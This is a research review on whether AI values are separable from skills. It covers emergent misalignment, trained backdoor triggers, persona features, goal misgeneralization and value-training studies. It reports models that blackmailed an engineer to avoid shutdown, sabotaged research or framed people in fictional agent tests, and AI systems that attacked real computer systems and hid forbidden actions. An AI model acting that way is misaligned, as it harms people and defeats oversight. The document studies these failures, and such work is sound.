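These figures measure tasks, not values, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately write of "adapted" models instead of "aligned" ones. A researcher could define refusing dangerous requests as a task and measure its complexity, but a low figure would not show that values are thin. A 545-byte program raised a mathematics score by more than 40 points by drawing on abilities that the 32 billion weights already contained, so its length does not measure the size of those abilities. A short program that changes a model's conduct could likewise draw on stored dispositions, since picking one of a million characters takes only 20 bits, however much information the network stores about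 each.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is more direct evidence about values. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The broad effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model had apparently learned more from what the code implied about its author than from the code itself.

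A second model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. This rule excludes gibberish, but a model can write coherently and still have lost some of its skills.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested skills directly. They fine-tuned one version of each of four models on insecure code and another on secure code. GPT-4.1's average alignment score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 after training on insecure code, but was 93.6 after training on secure code. On 228 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, no model's score fell by a statistically detectable amount. Two models scored about 2.3 points lower, and the test was too small to rule out a slight loss.

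The change to the weights can be small as well. Researchers often fine-tune a model through an adapter, a set of extra numbers that modifies the original weights. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix W as follows:

W_new = W + b aᵀ

*a* and *b* are lists of numbers. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, the adapter has 10,240 numbers but can alter all 26 million entries. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that one such adapter can cause emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) explains that Turner and colleagues also trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, because models trained on insecure code tended to answer ordinary questions incoherently. More coherent answers make the misalignment easier to interpret, but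 researchers still need to test the models' skills separately.

Broad misalignment can decrease as an adapter gets larger. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied the rank of adapters trained on insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. As the rank rose, the share of coherent prose answers that were misaligned fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, while the habit of writing insecure code grew stronger. They suggest that a larger adapter has room to learn the specific habit. A tiny adapter may cause broad misalignment because a general change of character takes fewer numbers to specify. On this account, the adapter's size reflects how easily training can reach a disposition, and the disposition could be much larger than the adapter.

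### A character that was already there

Several studies have found signs that the misaligned character exists before the harmful training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared activations inside OpenAI models before and after fine-tuning. A feature they call a "toxic persona" controlled emergent misalignment most strongly, and it also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This favours the selector reading, since fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a disposition the model had already learned in pretraining.

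Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, deliberately trained models to switch character in response to a trigger, such as a rare word. They fine-tuned the models on 500 prompts that began with the trigger and had malicious answers, and on 500 prompts without the trigger that had harmless answers. The malicious character then appeared strongly only after the trigger. One set of weights can evidently hold both dispositions, and a word in the prompt can determine which one the model shows.

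Su and colleagues also trained models on answers in an evil character without any trigger. The models' MMLU scores hardly changed, whereas training on incorrect advice lowered scores across subjects. Whether a model keeps its skills may therefore depend on what the examples teach, since learning wrong facts can damage its knowledge, but a model playing a malicious character can use the same knowledge for different ends.

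Nadaf looked for a stored character in one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference for each of four subjects. The directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give less than 0.001.

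Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these persona directions from its activations:

h_new = h − U Uᵀ h

Here h is the list of activations at a layer, and the columns of U are the directions to remove.

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with random directions removed | 27.5% |
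| No fine-tuning, with the persona directions added | Up to 45.4% |

In the last treatment, at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A few directions could hardly contain all the reckless advice someone might give about health, money or sport, so the rest of the network must have supplied it, as would be expected if the directions acted as a selector.

But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson. Its score for following the bad advice in training fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This does not show that the model lost a skill, because giving reckless advice in one subject may be part of the reckless character. The score also came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so any change that made every answer safe would have lowered it. Nadaf did not test the model's general capabilities afterward, and removing the directions may have left it unable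 to represent bad characters at all.

If the bad values were a thin layer, it should be possible to cut them out after fine-tuning. Nadaf tried three edits to the weights, and all failed:

1. Nadaf tried to isolate the model's standing disposition from its ability to portray a bad character on request. The resulting edit reduced the ability to portray one at least as much as it reduced the disposition.
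2. Subtracting the persona part of the weight change, which was only 0.3% of the total, did not make the model less misaligned.
3. Nadaf cleared the persona directions from the weights that write into the activations. The same push still made the model misaligned, and about 97% of the persona signal had formed again in the space that Nadaf had cleared.

All three edits used the same rough method to convert activation directions into weight changes, so a better method might succeed. Removing the directions from the activations of an already misaligned model cut its misalignment by about a third. Nadaf's fine-tunes also failed to reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

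Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced the change to particular attention heads. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on three kinds of harmful advice and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three fine-tuned models. As each model generated text, they replaced the output of its top five heads with what those heads would have produced in the original model.

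| Training | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers were at least as coherent as before. Scores on 30 mathematics questions changed by at most one question, but a test that short could miss a substantial loss of skill. The main experiment used only nine prompts. The five heads could be a thin layer of values, or they could be passing on a signal that activates a disposition stored elsewhere.

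### One setting or several

Misaligned models differ in kind as well as degree, whereas a single switch between good and bad values should produce models that differ mainly in degree. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems.

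The internal changes are also varied. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and getting around restrictions, and weakened features for refusal and empathy. Between 7% and 27% of features changed under harmful or harmless fine-tuning, though a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change.

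Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. To separate misalignment from lost capability, they also tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

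For example, a rise from 40% to 70% gives a shift of 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Model | Average shift | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
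| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

Six of the eight models lost less than two points of capability, so most models' conduct could change without much loss of measured skill. The most misaligned model also lost the most capability, and some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Several models became much less coherent even when their test scores did not drop much, which we would not expect if values were a cleanly separate layer.

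Fine-tuned models with the same overall score also often behaved differently. Among pairs with the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.425 on deception but by less than 0.07 on every other behaviour. If fine-tuning operates a selector, the selector must have many settings or be able to blend several dispositions.

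Costa and Vicente found another side effect that did not show up on the MMLU questions. They asked each model to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters, rating each item from 0 to 5. GPT-4o originally chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent in all four models.

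Training on insecure code seems to have damaged a skill, the ability to play many distinct characters. This supports the entangled reading and complicates the selector reading, because fine-tuning apparently changed the stored characters as well as choosing among them. But much of the damage also appeared after training on secure code, and the effects were smaller in models trained on bad advice. Questionnaire answers, like trait vectors, are weak evidence about a model's goals.

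### Reversal and relearning

Quick reversal may have a simpler explanation than either a thin layer or a selector. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to push a model back towards what it learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a compressed version of all its training data. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that a small disturbance affects the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

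change in fit to a dataset ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the data for later training, the same disturbance would harm the fit to the later data 10,000 times as much.

Ji and colleagues tested this by training small models on up to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. The models that had seen the most examples in the first stage began the second with the best scores, but their scores fell fastest. The decline then slowed, as expected if the models were approaching their pretrained behaviour. The early fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

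This account does not require a separate layer of values. The tone of film reviews reverted in much the same way as safety did, and a skill that a model learned late from little data should be as easy to lose as values are. How quickly fine-tuning reverses values may depend more on when and how much developers trained them than on where the network stores them.

However, harmful training does more than return a model to its pretrained state. If it only removed a layer of values, the resulting model should behave like the pretrained one. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned and pretrained models question by question and found correlations of only about 0.3 between their average harmlessness scores. In the two larger question sets, most misaligned models also differed significantly from the pretrained model in their typical scores. Some of the misalignment may come from forgetting earlier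 safety training, but the harmful examples must also have taught or strengthened something.

Bad values are easy to reverse too. Wang and colleagues restored the alignment of a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found the same quick recovery in other models and then tested relearning. They trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until each model's score was back near its original level, and then trained them towards it again. Models that had received more of the initial training relearned the behaviour faster, whether it was safety, misalignment or the tone of film reviews.

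The reversal had therefore hidden some of the earlier lesson without erasing it. Similarly, a robot lost the ability to open a drawer when researchers subtracted a task vector, but it relearned the skill quickly. A thin layer would not speed up relearning if the reversal had completely overwritten it, though it might if part of it remained. A selector explains why relearning is fast, but explaining why longer initial training makes it faster still requires a further assumption. That training may have strengthened the stored disposition or made it easier to activate. The entangled reading also allows for a trace, since the reversal might not affect many of the weights that the initial training changed.

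Huang and colleagues found that after a misaligned model had been retrained until its answers looked normal, a few steps of harmful training could bring the bad disposition back. A developer therefore cannot assume that such retraining has removed the disposition.

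## How would each view expect a network to fail on unfamiliar inputs?

The separable and entangled views also make predictions about unintended failures when a trained network receives inputs that differ in kind from its training data. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution.

Suppose a network has a distinct objective plus general skills. Training can leave it with the wrong objective if the right and wrong ones lead to the same actions on every training input. On an unfamiliar input where they lead to different actions, the network should pursue the wrong objective with all its usual skill. It should also pursue the same thing in every new situation, because one objective directs all its behaviour.

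If the network is a collection of situation-specific responses, what it pursues on an unfamiliar input should depend on which cues are present, since the input will usually contain only some of the cues that triggered those responses in training. If the network learned a skill only as part of one response, the skill should fail wherever the cue for that response is missing.

The two views also differ about how far a deliberate change of values should reach.

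| | Separable view | Entangled view |
|---|---|---|
| What the network pursues | One wrong goal in all new situations | Different things, depending on the cues present |
| What happens to its skills | They survive and serve the wrong goal | They break down along with its values |
| Reach of training that corrects its values | Every situation | Situations similar to those in the training |

Some outcomes fit both views. A network may lack the skill to handle a new kind of obstacle, whatever its goal. It may also repeat what always worked in training, which could reflect either a wrong goal or a habit. Under both views, more varied training should reduce failures.

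The separable view yields predictions only if the network's goal is fairly simple. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour, some reward function fits it, so a defender of the view could explain erratic behaviour by a goal with a separate clause for each situation. But we couldn't use such a goal to predict what the network would do in the next situation.

### The coin experiment

Langosco and colleagues trained their coin agent on computer-generated levels in which the obstacles and enemies varied but the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then tested it with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. If the agent died or got stuck, they counted this as a failure of its skills. If it missed the coin but reached the end of the level, they called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stayed competent but pursued an unintended goal.

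The agent generally ignores coins, but it collects many that lie on its way, so the number it collects does not show that it ignores them. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have got more coins only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When it missed a coin, it kept moving right and did not go back.

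Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level. The coin may therefore have attracted them a little, although their tendency to run right was much stronger.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents became far more likely to go for it in the test, and more randomisation increased that likelihood further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect them anywhere in the level.

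These results match the separable view's prediction that a network will competently pursue one wrong goal. But they are weaker evidence for a division inside the network than they seem. In training, the obstacles varied but the coin stayed in the same place, so an agent could do well without ever looking for the coin, as long as it could cope with new obstacles. A policy made of habits such as "run right" and "jump when there is a gap ahead" would therefore fail in the same way. The 2% result does not decide the matter either, because 2% of 100,000 training levels is 2,000 levels, which is plenty for learning a new habit of approaching coins. A better test would use levels where the agent has to go a long way left, past unfamiliar obstacles, before it can get any further right. An agent with the goal of getting to the right would make the detour, while one with a habit of running right would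 get stuck.

The agent ran through a passable end wall even though its value function assigned a higher value to staying beside the wall. This is a problem for the idea that the policy and the value function share one objective, because if both had used the same stored goal, they should have made the same mistake.

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to open chests with keys it collected, rewarding it for each chest opened. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This again looks like competent pursuit of a wrong goal. But the game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. This would not help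 an agent whose goal was to have keys, because it already had the ones displayed. Pictures of keys seem to have triggered the pursuit, as the entangled view would predict, though the agent could also have had the goal of getting keys and mistaken the displayed ones for keys it had not yet collected.

### Preferences among unfamiliar objects

The coin agent had only one obvious alternative to the coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents many more ways to go wrong. Their agents navigated 8 × 8 mazes from images and earned 1 point for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They lost 0.1 points for every other step.

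Brown and Young trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object, which produced 96 more agents. They tested all 108 in mazes with two objects, and an agent might have trained on neither. The test objects included a new colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 episodes, for a total of almost 3 million episodes.

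Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between, say, a green ring and a black diamond. Its choices might have followed no pattern. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent and assuming that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Under this formula, an agent that chooses A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 2 to 1, must choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1. It cannot choose A over B, B over C and C over A each more than half the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object an agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right for 89.73% of those pairs.

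The entangled view gives no reason to expect such consistent choices, but it is compatible with them. If each feature of an object attracts the agent by a fixed amount, and the agent tends to go towards the object with the greater total, its choices will fit the formula even though it has only a set of separate attractions. Averaging over 100 mazes also hides any effect of the layout. Distance to the cheese influenced the cheese-seeking network, and a similar influence here would mostly cancel out.

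### Old values under new ones

To see which features the agents preferred, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with a given feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent trained to find red crosses preferred crosses of other colours to other red things. But Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more than shape for an agent trained to find a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

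After the second stage of training, the agent still valued the features it had learned to value in the first, even when the second goal lacked them. If both goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. The order of the two stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences significantly.

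Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that simulates training on 10 numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. There is one number for each of the four colours and six shapes, and together they form a list *w*. An object is a list φ with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The model calculates

value of an object = φ · S w

P(agent reaches it when it is the only object) = exp(value) / (1 + exp(value))

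S is a table of numbers that sets how fast the agent learns to value each feature. It also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another, which happened in the real agents. To simulate a stage of training, the program adjusts *w* by gradient ascent to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A second term, with strength τ, rewards uncertainty and so prevents the value from growing for ever. With enough steps, the value of the goal object settles at 1/τ, and *w* has changed by

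change in w = [(1/τ − current value of the goal) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

The agent learns in proportion to the shortfall in the goal's current value. If it already values the goal highly because of one feature, it learns little about the other.

For example, let 1/τ be 5, and let S multiply shapes by 2 and colours by 1, with no effects between features. An agent that starts with no preferences will then have these values after training:

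| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.2 | 1 | 4.8 | 0 |

After training on red crosses alone, the agent values a black cross at 4 and a red ring at 1, so it should choose the cross about 95% of the time. Later training on black rings doesn't change how much it values red crosses. Later training on black crosses barely teaches it to value black, because it already values crosses. If it trains on black crosses first and red crosses second, its preference between the colours is reversed.

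Brown and Young fitted the real model's 57 adjustable numbers to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The model predicted the agents' choices better than a version that considered only the last goal. When fitted to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounted for little of the variation overall. They trained each agent only once, and used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm for all of them.

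Neither view predicted this combination of results. The preferences of an agent trained on red crosses and then on black rings were spread over many features and still reflected its earlier training. If training wrote a goal into a slot, the second goal should have replaced the first, and the agent should have stopped preferring red crosses. But 10 numbers described what each agent would pursue across hundreds of unfamiliar situations, and the agent could walk through a maze to objects it had never seen. These results are good evidence for descriptive separability. Brown and Young inferred the numbers from behaviour and did not try to edit them, so it remains unknown whether anything in the network corresponds to them.

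### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Language models rarely face a choice as simple as one between two objects, but researchers can ask whether their errors all go the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its behaviour differs from one attempt to the next. Suppose two models write code that is run on ten tests. One always fails the same five tests, and the other passes each test half the time, so both fail five tests on average. The first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model's error is half bias and half variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

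Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, software problems, and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

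Because harder questions may lead to longer reasoning, Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate. Yet giving models a larger budget for reasoning made their errors slightly more coherent. Longer reasoning does not by itself seem to make a model incoherent, and a model may reason for longer when it is unsure.

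The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisier. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step algorithm for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, variance came to account for most of their error.

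Hägele and colleagues expect very capable AIs to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This seems to count only weakly against the separable view, because the errors of a system with a distinct goal can still vary widely if its skills are unreliable. A chess player who always wants to win, for example, may blunder differently in every game. Consistent errors are not evidence of a wrong goal either, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably just has a fact wrong.

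The measure also misses most of what the entangled view predicts. Hägele and colleagues measured variance across repeats of the same question, whereas the entangled view predicts that behaviour will change between situations. A network that always lied about medicine and always told the truth about law would have no variance on any question, even though its honesty depended entirely on the subject. Their results show that these models often fail without consistently pursuing anything, which both views allow.

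### How far value training reaches

A more direct test is to train a model's values in one setting and check them in another. Anthropic tested Claude 4 models as agents in fictional scenarios, where they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Values learned in conversation did not fully carry over to work as an agent, as the entangled view would predict.

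Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports the same conclusion. They suggest that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. Its good conduct was partly tied to the character of Claude.

They then compared several kinds of further training on scenarios where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

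| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in 10,000 very similar scenarios helped surprisingly little. Examples that included reasons for behaving well worked much better. To get these reasons, Kutasov and colleagues told the model that wrote the examples to think openly about honesty, rules and human oversight, and removed this instruction before training.

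The advice data looked quite different from the test because a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, without any tools. Even so, training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that resembled the test, and it gave the best overall score on a broader check for misaligned behaviour. Much depended on the quality of the answers. Late in the data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to agree with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%.

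In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The success of the advice data would be hard to explain if the network had a separate response for each situation. Something in the network must affect both how the model advises users and what it does as an agent. It could be a goal, but it could also be a stored character that the training made more active, as seems to happen in reverse in emergent misalignment. The stories fit the second explanation well, since Kutasov and colleagues designed them to change how the model expects an AI to behave.

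Training on scenarios like those in the test had a narrower effect, greatly reducing misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have concluded that the model's values had changed, when the training had mainly changed its response to that kind of scenario.

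How a model generalizes from training can also depend on the values it learned earlier, as it did in the maze agents. Researchers at Anthropic gave two models documents that explained the same cheese preferences in different ways, one by a commitment to affordable goods and the other by support for American ones. They then fine-tuned both models on identical conversations about cheese. The first model came to favour affordability more generally, and the second came to favour America.

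Kutasov and colleagues showed that value training can affect behaviour in situations far from those in training, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) suggests that developers cannot yet count on this. Written seven months later, it reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

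The entangled view also predicts that changing a network's values will weaken its skills, but deliberate value training need not reduce them much. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, out of a model one at a time. The best methods largely preserved general capability, and they also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Because the agents were looking for methods that preserved capability, their success shows that some changes in conduct leave most skills intact, but an arbitrary change might do more damage.
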